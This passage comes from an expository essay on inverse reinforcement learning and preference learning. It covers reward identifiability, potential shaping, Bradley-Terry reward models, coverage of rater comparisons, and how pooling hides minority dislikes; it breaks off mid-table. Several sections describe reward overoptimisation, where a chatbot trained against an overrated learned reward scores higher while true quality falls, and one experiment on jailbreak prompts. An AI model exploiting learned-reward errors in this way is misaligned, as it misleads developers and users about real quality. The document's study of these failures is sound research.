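The inequalities also allow much stranger rewards. As with purchases, total indifference fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that assigning any positive reward to whatever the person did in each state and zero to everything else also fits. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards can have exactly the same optimal policies and still rank the remaining policies differently, unless there is only one state with two actions.

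Many algorithms nevertheless return a single reward, chosen by some further rule. Ng and Russell proposed favouring rewards under which the observed actions beat the next-best alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large reward numbers. In the walker's case, this rule sets M to 0, whether the walker is indifferent to M or dreads it. At M, the next-best alternative to walking on is to step back and then return, which wastes two steps. Once M is worth less than that, making it worse no longer widens the margin, and the penalty pulls its value to 0.

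### Rearranging the path

The observer can learn more by moving A. If A is nine steps beyond M and the walker passes M, then M is worth at most 10 − 9 = 1, and the dip is at least 9 deep. If instead the walker passes M when A is seven steps beyond it but stops at M when A is eight steps beyond, then M is worth between 2 and 3, and the dip is between 7 and 8 deep.

Moving A farther away cannot put a lower limit on M's value if M is bad enough. Suppose M is worth −30 and A is twelve steps beyond it. Going on to A is worth −2, but the walker can take one step away from M and stop at an ordinary spot, for −1. However far away A is, the observer learns only that M is worth at most −1. To learn more, the observer would have to block off the ordinary spots or increase the penalty for leaving M. An observer can put a lower limit on the value of a place only by using an environment where the person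 would choose to stop there.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of this kind on a grid with walls. An agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. This behaviour is consistent with a reward at x alone, but also with an additional, smaller reward at another square y. When the experimenter rebuilds the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y. If the agent discounts by a factor of 0.8 per step, seven extra steps reduce the value of x to about 21%, so y must be worth at least about a fifth of x.

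Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change what the agent would do in any environment. They call this ambiguity representational and regard it as harmless. They call the rest experimental, because further experiments can remove it. If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

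Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament. It then compares every other state with a gamble between these two. Suppose the worst place on the walker's map is a swamp worth −10, and A, worth 10, is the best. The experimenter offers the walker either M or a gamble with an even chance of A or the swamp. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so if the walker takes it, M is worth at most 0. The next gamble then has a three-quarter chance of the swamp and is worth −5 on average. Each choice halves the range of possible values for M, so after ten choices the experimenter knows its value to within 0.02. They consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have such complete control over an environment.

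They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could change a grid of 100 squares only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried still had an average worst error above 5, on a reward scale of 0 to 10.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the experimenter can keep the surroundings fixed and add bonuses to the rewards. For example, if the demonstrator stops at M when offered a bonus of 4 for doing so, the alternative is worth at most 4 more than M, and otherwise it is worth at least 4 more. By adjusting the bonuses for all states at once, the learner again finds all the rewards after a number of demonstrations that grows with log(1/ε).

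Someone who builds an assistant usually cannot choose the tasks its user will bring. For this case, Amin and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a set of candidate rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and asks for a demonstration whenever the user finds its behaviour clearly worse than their own. Each mistake removes a fixed fraction of the candidates, so the number of mistakes has a limit proportional to d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. This also limits mistakes about M, even if the learner never finds out what M is worth, but the first such mistake may already be serious for the user.

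### When behaviour varies

All this assumes that people never make mistakes. Most current methods instead assume that a person maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, where entropy measures how evenly the person spreads those choices over the available actions. This gives the logit choice rule with Q/λ as the value of each action, where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Every action then has a positive probability, so the observed point lies inside the polytope, and how often the walker stops at M by mistake indicates how bad M is.

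Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much such behaviour leaves open. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that it leads to state s′. Choose any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces the observed behaviour and gives each state the long-run value v(s):

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

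With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 rewards to find. The observed probabilities give only 10 independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each state. The remaining 5 numbers are the values v(s), which the observer can set freely.

Changing these values amounts to potential shaping. If γ is 0.9, we can add 5 to the reward of every action taken at M and subtract 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the reward of every action that leads to M. A person who walks into M loses 4.5 now and gains 5 one step later, and the two cancel after discounting. A person who starts at M gains 5 whatever they do. The adjustment changes no choices, so no record of behaviour in this environment can show whether it belongs in the reward.

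Econometricians had already studied this problem in models of repeated choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones, and adds that the observer is also free to change the reward of anything that never happens under the observed behaviour.

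Other recent work selects one reward from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a reward by least squares, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. These rules give an algorithm a definite target, but they don't make the selected reward more likely to be the person's own unless there is an independent reason to expect people's rewards to be simple.

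The ambiguity is harmless within the original environment. Skalse and Abate show that all rewards that fit logit behaviour there rank every policy in the same order, including policies the person would hardly ever follow. But they also show that this ranking depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. It remains correct if the observer misjudges the overall level of noise, but any other departure from the logit rule can make it wrong.

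The inequalities return when there are limits on what a person may do. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, with λ equal to 1. Without limits, the person would take the better action 88% of the time, and an observer could infer the difference of 2 from that rate. If a safety rule caps the better action at 75%, the person takes it exactly that often. An observer who overlooks the rule would then infer a difference of log 3, or about 1.1, while one who knows about it can infer only that the difference is at least that large, because the person would behave the same way if it were 2 or 200.

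They give a second example with no safety rule and a different penalty in place of entropy. The person then always takes the better action, so the observer again learns only a lower limit on how much better it is. Entropy makes recovery up to potential shaping possible because it guarantees that people take each action at least some of the time. If a person never chooses a compromise, even by mistake, that guarantee fails for compromises, where the observer most needs it.

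### Using the reward somewhere else

Potential shaping becomes a problem when someone uses the learned reward in a new environment. Suppose turning left at a fork used to lead to M, and the observer has settled on the shaped reward that subtracts 4.5 from every action leading there. After a new path is built, turning left leads to A instead. The learned reward still subtracts 4.5 from turning left, but the walker no longer passes through M and so never receives the 5 that offset the subtraction. A system that plans with this reward undervalues the new path to A.

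The adjustment could as easily have been 5,000 as 5, so even a tiny change in where actions lead can alter the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for rewards that may also depend on the next state. If the new environment differs from the old one in even a single state, some rewards that fitted equally well in the old environment are as far apart as possible in the new one. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, except where actions make no difference to what happens next.

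Observing the same person in two environments can remove the ambiguity. The person's choices in each environment leave a separate set of values v(s) undetermined, but the reward must be the same in both. Cao and colleagues therefore set the two formulas for the reward equal to each other. With 5 states and 3 actions, this gives 15 equations for 10 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Observing two people with the same reward but different patience can also remove the ambiguity.

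Rolland and colleagues give a computable test for "differ enough". They arrange the transition probabilities of both environments in a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, so in this example the rank must be 9.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays ambiguous, however many observations we have, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends neither on the person's actions nor on the rest of the state. The walker would take the same path whether they loved sunshine or were indifferent to it. This ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can change the weather, but it would matter for a system that could. The same is true of any part of a person's circumstances that they have never been able to influence.

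The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids that contain the same kinds of square in different layouts. A learner taught on the first grid recovers a reward that works on both. Teaching on the second grid leaves a wider range of possible rewards, some of which fail on the first, and unlimited feedback on the second grid would not help.

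A learner can aim to recover less than the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which observing two environments is enough for good behaviour in a particular third one, even though the reward remains ambiguous. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports a 2022 result that sufficiently independent environments guarantee transfer without full identification. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set the more demanding goal of finding a reward that works under every small change to the transition probabilities and every level of the safety limits. They prove that, under entropy-regularised behaviour, this requires identifying the reward up to a constant.

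### People who care about the whole pattern

These theorems all assume that a person adds up rewards. Apart from discounting, the tenth day by the sea then adds as much as the first, however the traveller has spent the days between. The holiday-maker with utility x² + y², who dislikes splitting a holiday, does not value days this way, so we need a utility function of the whole occupancy measure to describe their preferences.

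Researchers have mostly studied concave utilities of this kind, which describe people who like mixtures. Çelikok and colleagues restate a lemma by Zahavy and colleagues that, for some concave utilities, no stationary reward (a fixed number for each state and action) has the same set of best policies as the utility. For example, a guard may want to spend equal time at two gates. If one gate has a higher reward, the best policy is to stay there. If the rewards are equal, an even split is among the best policies, but so is staying at one gate forever.

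Çelikok and colleagues show what can go wrong when an observer ignores this. In their example, a captain can sail to port A for a reward of 10, port B for 5, or port C for 1, and entering the dangerous waters nearby gives a reward of −100. The short route to A passes close to the danger. The captain is under mental strain and expects to make steering errors, and so heads for B by a more forgiving route. Under the true rewards, a captain who steered perfectly would go to A. Standard inverse reinforcement learning therefore excludes the true rewards from the set that fits, however many voyages the observer records. Çelikok and colleagues propose rewards that depend on the occupancy measure as well as on the state and action. Finding such rewards is the same problem as inferring what players want in a certain kind of game with a very large population.

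People who dislike mixtures have convex utilities, but their behaviour in a single environment gives the observer no sign of this. A convex function's value at a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of its values at the points mixed. Every point of the polytope is a mixture of corners, so some corner is always among the best choices. For every corner, there is also a stationary reward that makes it the only best choice. The observer can therefore explain a single choice of corner perfectly with an additive reward, and will then value a compromise at the average of the extremes.

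When the utility is smooth, its derivative gives a reward the observer might find. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) shows that close to any given policy, such a utility behaves like an ordinary reward equal to its derivative there. If the observer uses the derivative at the person's best policy as the reward, no other policy scores higher than that one. But this reward approximates the utility only near that policy, and an even compromise is far from it.

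Observing choices in several environments can reveal the mistake. The three holiday-makers again have utilities x + y, x² + y² and max(x, y), but x and y are now the long-run shares of days they spend by the sea and in the mountains. They spend any other days at home, which adds no utility. In the first environment they choose freely each day but lose a tenth of their mountain days to travel. In each of the others they must choose between two tours.

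| Utility | Free choice each day | Half sea, half mountains, or 80% sea and 20% home | Half sea, half mountains, or 80% mountains and 20% home |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | Always the sea | Half and half (1 against 0.8) | Half and half (1 against 0.8) |
| x² + y² | Always the sea | 80% sea (0.64 against 0.5) | 80% mountains (0.64 against 0.5) |
| max(x, y) | Always the sea | 80% sea (0.8 against 0.5) | 80% mountains (0.8 against 0.5) |

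The first column does not distinguish the three people. For the people who dislike splitting, the other two columns rule out every stationary reward except one that makes all three places equally good. Let a day by the sea be worth s, a day in the mountains m, and a day at home 0. Choosing the sea when home was available means s is at least 0. Choosing the 80% sea tour requires 0.8s ≥ 0.5s + 0.5m, so m is at most 0.6s. By the same reasoning, choosing the 80% mountain tour requires s to be at most 0.6m. The only solution is s = m = 0, which is the uninformative reward.

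Prices could not have produced this evidence, because they never make the even split an endpoint of the menu. The tours do, and the other endpoint is a smaller extreme than usual. The experimenter could also measure the depth by reducing the share of sea days in the alternative tour. The second holiday-maker would switch to the mixed tour when the share fell below 71%, and the third when it fell below 50%.

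Bonuses would not have worked here, although they can measure the value of M. Suppose the holiday-makers can choose freely between sea and mountains, lose no days to travel, and are paid for each day by the sea. As with prices, someone with utility x² + y² and someone with utility x⁴ + y⁴ then make the same choices and never split their days, although the first values an even split at 0.5 and the second at 0.125, against 1 for either extreme. Zahavy and colleagues recall the general result in terms of costs. In terms of utilities, the responses to every possible set of bonuses can determine only the lowest concave function that lies on or above the utility function, not whether or how far utility dips below it.

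Whether a dislike of compromise needs a non-linear utility also depends on what the state includes. An occupancy measure averages over everything that might happen, so a single coin toss between a lifetime of sea holidays and a lifetime of mountain holidays gives the same shares as alternating between sea and mountains. Someone who hates splitting a holiday may not mind the coin toss. A modeller can distinguish the coin toss from a split holiday by including in the state how many days of the current holiday the traveller has already spent in each place. A split holiday then has its own reward, as M does, and a traveller who never splits one shows only that this reward is no higher than that of the holidays they took instead.

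## Work out what comparisons by human raters leave open

We can ask someone who never buys a split holiday to choose between five days in each place and six days by the sea. We would learn something from either answer that we could not learn from their purchases at market prices. Chatbot developers collect many such answers from raters, who compare two responses to the same request, or prompt. Hotelling's limit does not apply to these comparisons in principle, but some of it remains because raters may never see a compromise response and developers usually pool many people's answers.

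### Fitting a reward model to pairs

Most developers assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the logit choice rule for two options. If r(y) is the reward of response y, a rater prefers y to z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The developer then looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write this as minimising an average over all pairs. If a share p of raters prefers y to z, the pair contributes

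−p log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

Let A be ten days by the sea, B ten days in the mountains and M five days of each. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to M, the best fit puts A above M by log(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 prefer A, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that comparisons determine only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. In a real system, a neural network calculates the reward from the text, so each comparison also shifts the rewards of similar responses, which lets the network score responses that nobody compared.

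Unlike a straight budget, a pair can offer M without also offering something better. For example, it can offer a choice between M and a shorter holiday by the sea, like the choice between tours in the previous section. Asking this once with eight days by the sea and once with six is enough to tell the three holiday-makers apart. The one with utility x + y prefers M both times, the one with x² + y² prefers it only to the six days, and the one with max(x, y) never prefers it.

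### Which responses raters get to compare

This works only if a rater sees M. Han and colleagues describe the usual procedure as mechanical. The developer starts with a reference model, which is the chatbot before it learns from preferences. The reference model generates a few responses to each prompt, and raters compare one pair or every pair. If the model produces a certain kind of compromise once in 1,000 responses, then 10,000 prompts with one pair each will yield only about 20 pairs that contain it.

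Responses that people dislike may also be rare, because a reference model learns largely by imitating what people write, and people seldom write what they and their readers dislike. But a model can also have tendencies of its own, so the missing responses are not always compromises.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much a model's usual responses can hide differences in people's preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, participants chose among one balanced response, two that expressed opposite values (such as secular and traditional), and a standard response from a Llama model. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned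 towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

Taking more samples from the same model helped little. Averaged across models, a set of four responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They also trained chatbots on both kinds of set, using an AI judge to pick the response closer to a given value. Chatbots fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original at expressing that value only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on deliberately varied samples beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled both kinds of set, so the difference came from the responses it had to choose from.

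In this survey the models mostly left out one of the extremes. Averaging people's scores can also hide a taste for extremes. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for one pole, 0 for the other and 0.5 for the balanced response, then averaged each participant's scores. Most averages were near the middle. But someone who always chooses the balanced response averages 0.5, and so does someone who chooses each pole half the time. Even the individual choices would not settle what the second person thinks of balance, because picking the best of four responses does not show which one they liked least.

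### What theory says about coverage

Researchers use "coverage" to mean how well the compared responses represent those that a trained chatbot will produce. Several recent papers give error bounds that include a measure of coverage. One of them, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), recommends collecting comparisons closer to what the trained chatbot produces, but gives no rule for how many.

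Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove how much this can help in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They compare a learner that uses only pairs from the reference model with one that trains in rounds, each time collecting new pairs from its latest version. The number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows with 1/ε² for the first learner, but only with log(1/ε) for the second. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6. The second learner needs fewer comparisons because a better chatbot produces responses closer to the best ones, and comparing those is more informative for the next round.

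This loop corrects overrated compromises better than underrated ones. If the learner overrates M, the next version produces M more often, raters reject it, and the reward for M falls. If the learner underrates M, the next version produces M less often, and the mistake may never be discovered. New rounds can therefore stop a chatbot from offering a bad compromise without showing how bad it is.

Kim and colleagues' theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that the ideal chatbot's own responses vary along every feature on which the reward depends. If some feature marks only compromises that everybody dislikes, the ideal chatbot hardly ever produces them, and the assumption nearly fails. Kim and colleagues can drop the assumption if the developer designs the set of pairs before training instead of taking whatever the chatbot generates. Han and colleagues also select informative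 pairs from a larger pool of generated responses and find that this makes better use of the raters' time, but this method can't select a compromise that isn't in the pool.

### Searching where raters have not looked

A missing comparison matters more once a developer trains the chatbot to seek high rewards. The usual objective, which Han and colleagues state, is the average learned reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. If the trained chatbot's policy gives response y the probability π(y), and the reference model's policy gives it π₀(y), the KL divergence is

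Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the learned reward of M is too high by e, the odds of M against a correctly scored response are too high by a factor of exp(e/β).

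Suppose the reference model offers M 1% of the time and otherwise offers A or B, which are equally good. Raters never saw M. They would have scored it 3 lower than A or B, but the network's reward for it is 1 higher. A network could make this mistake if it had learned that more days in either place are good but each extra day adds less. For example, the function √x + √y, where x and y are the days spent in each place, gives about 4.5 for M and about 3.2 for A or B. The following figures come from the formula above, with the reward of A and B set to 0.

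| Weight β on staying close to the reference | How often the chatbot offers M | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.00 | −2.99 |

With the correct reward and β equal to 1, M would have fallen to 0.05%. Instead, as the developer optimises harder, the results get worse while appearing to improve.

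The mistake is harmful because it favours M over the other responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that if a learned reward is too high by the same amount everywhere, the highest-scoring response is still the best one.

The KL penalty only weakly discourages responses that are rare under the reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), averaged over the trained policy's responses. The number of comparisons needed to judge a policy grows with this ratio, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. If a policy always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 times, the ratio is 1,000 and the KL divergence is 6.9. If the reference model gives that response once in a million times, the ratio is 1,000,000, but the KL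 divergence only doubles, to 13.8. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in poorly covered regions, and they propose a penalty that grows with the ratio.

The problem remains in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the developer adjusts the chatbot's probabilities to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that such methods need the reference model to cover everything any candidate policy might produce. Training against a separate reward model, with fresh samples from the chatbot, needs coverage only of policies near the reference model. Song and colleagues note that even then, a small KL divergence allows some responses to become far more common than before.

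### How far optimisation can safely go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can buy. In their model, each possible response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. Given m comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference model is at most

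s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pm)}).

The first limit holds because a policy close to the reference model can't concentrate much on the best responses. The second holds because m comparisons involve at most 2m responses, and the developer has no information about any others. The best estimate for an uncompared response is then the average reward of all responses. If that response is a compromise that everyone dislikes, this estimate is too high.

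Because of the logarithm, more comparisons of the same kind raise the second limit only slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pm), moving further from the reference model cannot raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by replacing human raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so they could measure the "true" reward. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then picked the response with the highest learned reward from up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest true reward they reached grew roughly with √(log m), which explained 97% to 99% of its variation when the comparisons contained no noise. With noisy comparisons, the fit was slightly looser, and log m fitted marginally better for the smallest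 reward model.

An optimiser that selects from 8,192 candidates is much more likely to encounter a rare response than a rater who compares two. A response that occurs once in 1,000 samples has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a rater's pair, but a 99.97% chance of appearing among the 8,192 candidates. If the learned reward overrates that response, the optimiser will probably select it.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed experimentally that true reward first rises and then falls as a chatbot moves away from its reference model. The same pattern appeared in a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the score used for training, which came from written criteria instead of comparisons, kept rising to 72%. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often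 made training unstable or caused it to collapse, though larger reward models reduced the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. These experiments measure average quality without separating compromises from other responses, so it is unclear how much of the damage involves compromises.

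### Pooling people who disagree

Even if raters compare M with both extremes many times, developers usually combine all the raters' answers into one data set. Combining the answers hides different information depending on how the raters differ. For each of three groups of people who make no mistakes, the table shows the share who prefer one option to another.

| How the raters rank the options, best first | Prefer A to M | Prefer B to M | Prefer A to B |
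|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, M, B; half B, M, A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter each: A, B, M; B, A, M; M, A, B; M, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half A, B, M; half B, A, M | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the first group, nobody ranks the compromise, M, last, so everyone's ranking is compatible with convex preferences. In the second, half the people rank M last. The two groups produce identical pooled comparisons, and the reward model gives all three options the same reward in both cases. In the third group, everyone ranks M last, and the pooled data show this. Pooling can therefore hide a dislike of compromise when only some people have it, but not when everyone does.

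*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a similar example for LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' comparisons. Two populations with different preferences over six chatbots produce the same pairwise results, and so the same Bradley-Terry ranking.

Pooled data still set limits on how many people put M last. If 80% prefer A to M and 80% prefer B to M, at least 60% must prefer both, because the shares add up to 160% and only people counted in both can account for the excess over 100%. This calculation no longer holds if raters sometimes choose the option they like less. But a person with convex preferences finds at least one extreme no better than M. If people choose a worse option at most half the time, this person's probabilities of choosing A over M and B over M add up to at most 150%. The pooled total here is 160%, so some raters must still find M worse than both extremes.

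Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the criteria the rater applied. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against a randomly chosen alternative.

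The Borda count records how many people prefer an option but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of the students who rate it are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poor families, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The few students who need the grant lose far more from this than the others gain.

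In the same way, pooled comparisons can hide how far a compromise falls below the extremes. Suppose 60% of raters value the compromise M at 1 more than either extreme, 40% value it at 10 less, and half of each group prefers A to B. On average, M is worth 3.4 less than the extremes. But M wins 60% of its comparisons, so the reward model puts it log(60/40), or about 0.4, above them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit recovers that ranking if people's values vary independently around the average in the same way for every option, but that condition would not hold for a compromise that divides people more than the extremes do.

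The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the theorem for responses that a model generates with unequal frequencies, and describes the rule as favouring options that many people find acceptable. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, M second and B last, and 40% rank M first, B second and A last. A majority prefers A to M. But M always beats B, so if the three options appear equally often, M wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, and the reward model ranks M first. If B appears less than half as often as each of the others, the reward model ranks A first. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends partly on how often the reference model generates each option.

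Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the fit may smooth away minority preferences and reward raters who answer strategically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), however, cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training respects majority preferences if a single rater judges each pair. That result does not measure how much a minority dislikes the compromise. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) looks for a probability distribution over responses that reflects the sizes of the groups. If raters are evenly split between A and B, such a policy could offer each response half the time instead of always offering M.

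### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tested this on a public data set in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment gave the harmful response the higher reward for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they used one version of the new method and scored each response near the bottom of its distribution, the figure fell to 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

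This can show a developer that raters disagree about a compromise. But the method learns from the same pooled pairs, so it can't distinguish the first two groups in the table. To tell them apart, the developer has to record who answered and ask the same person to compare M with both A and B. Zhang and colleagues have released a data set that identifies which answers came from the same rater, so researchers can at least study people separately. Half of the 3,603 raters made 67 or more comparisons.

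A single person can also hold several strong priorities at once, a case that Flanigan and Si (2026) study in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. When someone like this must choose between two options that satisfy different priorities, the answer may misrepresent both. Flanigan and Si's model suggests that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. They also point out that some priorities, such as equal treatment, concern the whole pattern of decisions. A rater who sees one pair at a time cannot express these priorities, just as a fixed reward for each day cannot describe a traveller who cares about the mix.

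### Usage logs and the Shapley-Folkman theorem

Developers may also learn from what users do, without asking for comparisons. If they keep only totals of those actions, they can miss a dislike of compromise even when every user shares it.

Suppose a booking site has 100 customers who each spend 1,000 a year on a holiday in a single place. Each switches from the sea to the mountains when the price ratio, the price of a day by the sea divided by the price of a day in the mountains, passes a certain point. A customer with the utility max(ax, y), for example, switches at a. The switching points are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. At a price ratio of 0.5, all 100 customers go to the sea. One more switches to the mountains with each rise of 0.01, until at 1.5 nobody goes to the sea.

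As prices change, each customer's demand jumps, but total demand changes smoothly. When a day costs 100 in either place, 50 customers buy ten days by the sea and 50 buy ten in the mountains, an average of five days of each. The totals are the same as if every customer had convex preferences and spent a share of their budget on the sea equal to 1.5 minus the price ratio. An analyst who sees only the totals might conclude that the typical customer likes some of both and offer everyone five days in each place. Each customer would find this half as good as the holiday they chose.

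The Shapley-Folkman theorem explains why totals look convex. Suppose 100 customers all have the utility max(x, y). A total of 1,000 days by the sea could leave each of them as well off as a ten-day holiday would, and so could 990 by the sea and 10 in the mountains, or 500 of each. Per customer, these totals are (10, 0), (9.9, 0.1) and (5, 5). The possible averages are so close together that they almost fill the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). That line is an indifference curve of someone with utility x + y, so on average the customers look like one person with no gap, even though each of them has the deepest gap possible.

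d'Aspremont, Askari and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity, Feature Selection & the Shapley-Folkman Theorem*, state the theorem for any collection of sets. Here each set contains the holidays that one customer would accept. Fill the gaps in every set by adding all mixtures of its members, and take any total that these enlarged sets allow. The theorem guarantees that one can reach this total by giving mixtures to at most d customers, where d is the number of goods, and giving everyone else something from their original set. A total of 995 days by the sea and 5 in the mountains, for example, requires 99 customers to take ten days by the sea and one to split a holiday.

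To prove this, we can write each customer's holiday as a weighted mixture of acceptable ones. The weights must satisfy one equation for each of the two goods, and one for each customer so that the customer's weights add up to 1. With 100 customers, this makes 102 equations, and a standard result guarantees a solution with at most 102 positive weights. Each customer needs at least one positive weight, which leaves at most two extra, so at most two customers receive mixtures.

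D'Aspremont and colleagues also bound the distance between an average and the nearest average that needs no mixtures. For 100 customers who each accept only (10, 0) or (0, 10), the bound is 0.2 days, and the actual distance is never more than about 0.07. Both shrink towards zero as the number of customers grows.

The theorem concerns which totals are possible, so total demand would still jump if all 100 customers switched at the same price ratio. The booking example has no jump because its customers switch at different ratios.

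At equal prices, all 100 customers on the booking site rank the even split below both extremes, like the third group in the table. These totals hide that ranking, but pooled comparisons would have revealed it, because every answer would have favored an extreme over the split. Hotelling's limit would still apply to separate purchase records for each customer.

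## Choose questions that reach the hidden region and measure it

To learn what its customers think of split holidays, the booking site could offer them a menu with a curved edge, a plain choice between two holidays, or a choice between a sure compromise and a gamble. It could also repeat one question many times and record how often the customer changes their answer and how long each answer takes. The later methods in this list rest on stronger assumptions about the customer.

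### Menus with curved edges

Someone who dislikes compromises avoids the middle of a straight budget line because the extremes cost no more. A seller can change this by charging more for each additional day in the same place. Suppose x days by the sea cost x⁴ points and y days in the mountains cost y⁴. The first day by the sea then costs 1 point and the fifth costs 369. A customer with 1,250 points can buy five days in each place, or 5.95 days in one place and none in the other. The edge of this menu, x⁴ + y⁴ = 1,250, bulges away from the origin.

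Two straight limits that apply at once also make the edge of the menu bulge outward. Suppose a day by the sea costs 200 and takes an hour of travel, a day in the mountains costs 100 and takes two hours, and the customer has 1,500 to spend and 15 hours to travel. The customer can have five days in each place, which uses up both limits, but only 7.5 days in a single place, which uses up one of them. A steep quantity discount curves the edge inward. If the edge is √x + √y = √10, the customer can have ten days in one place but only 2.5 days in each.

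| Utility | Quantity discount | Limits on money and travel | 1,250 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 days in one place | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
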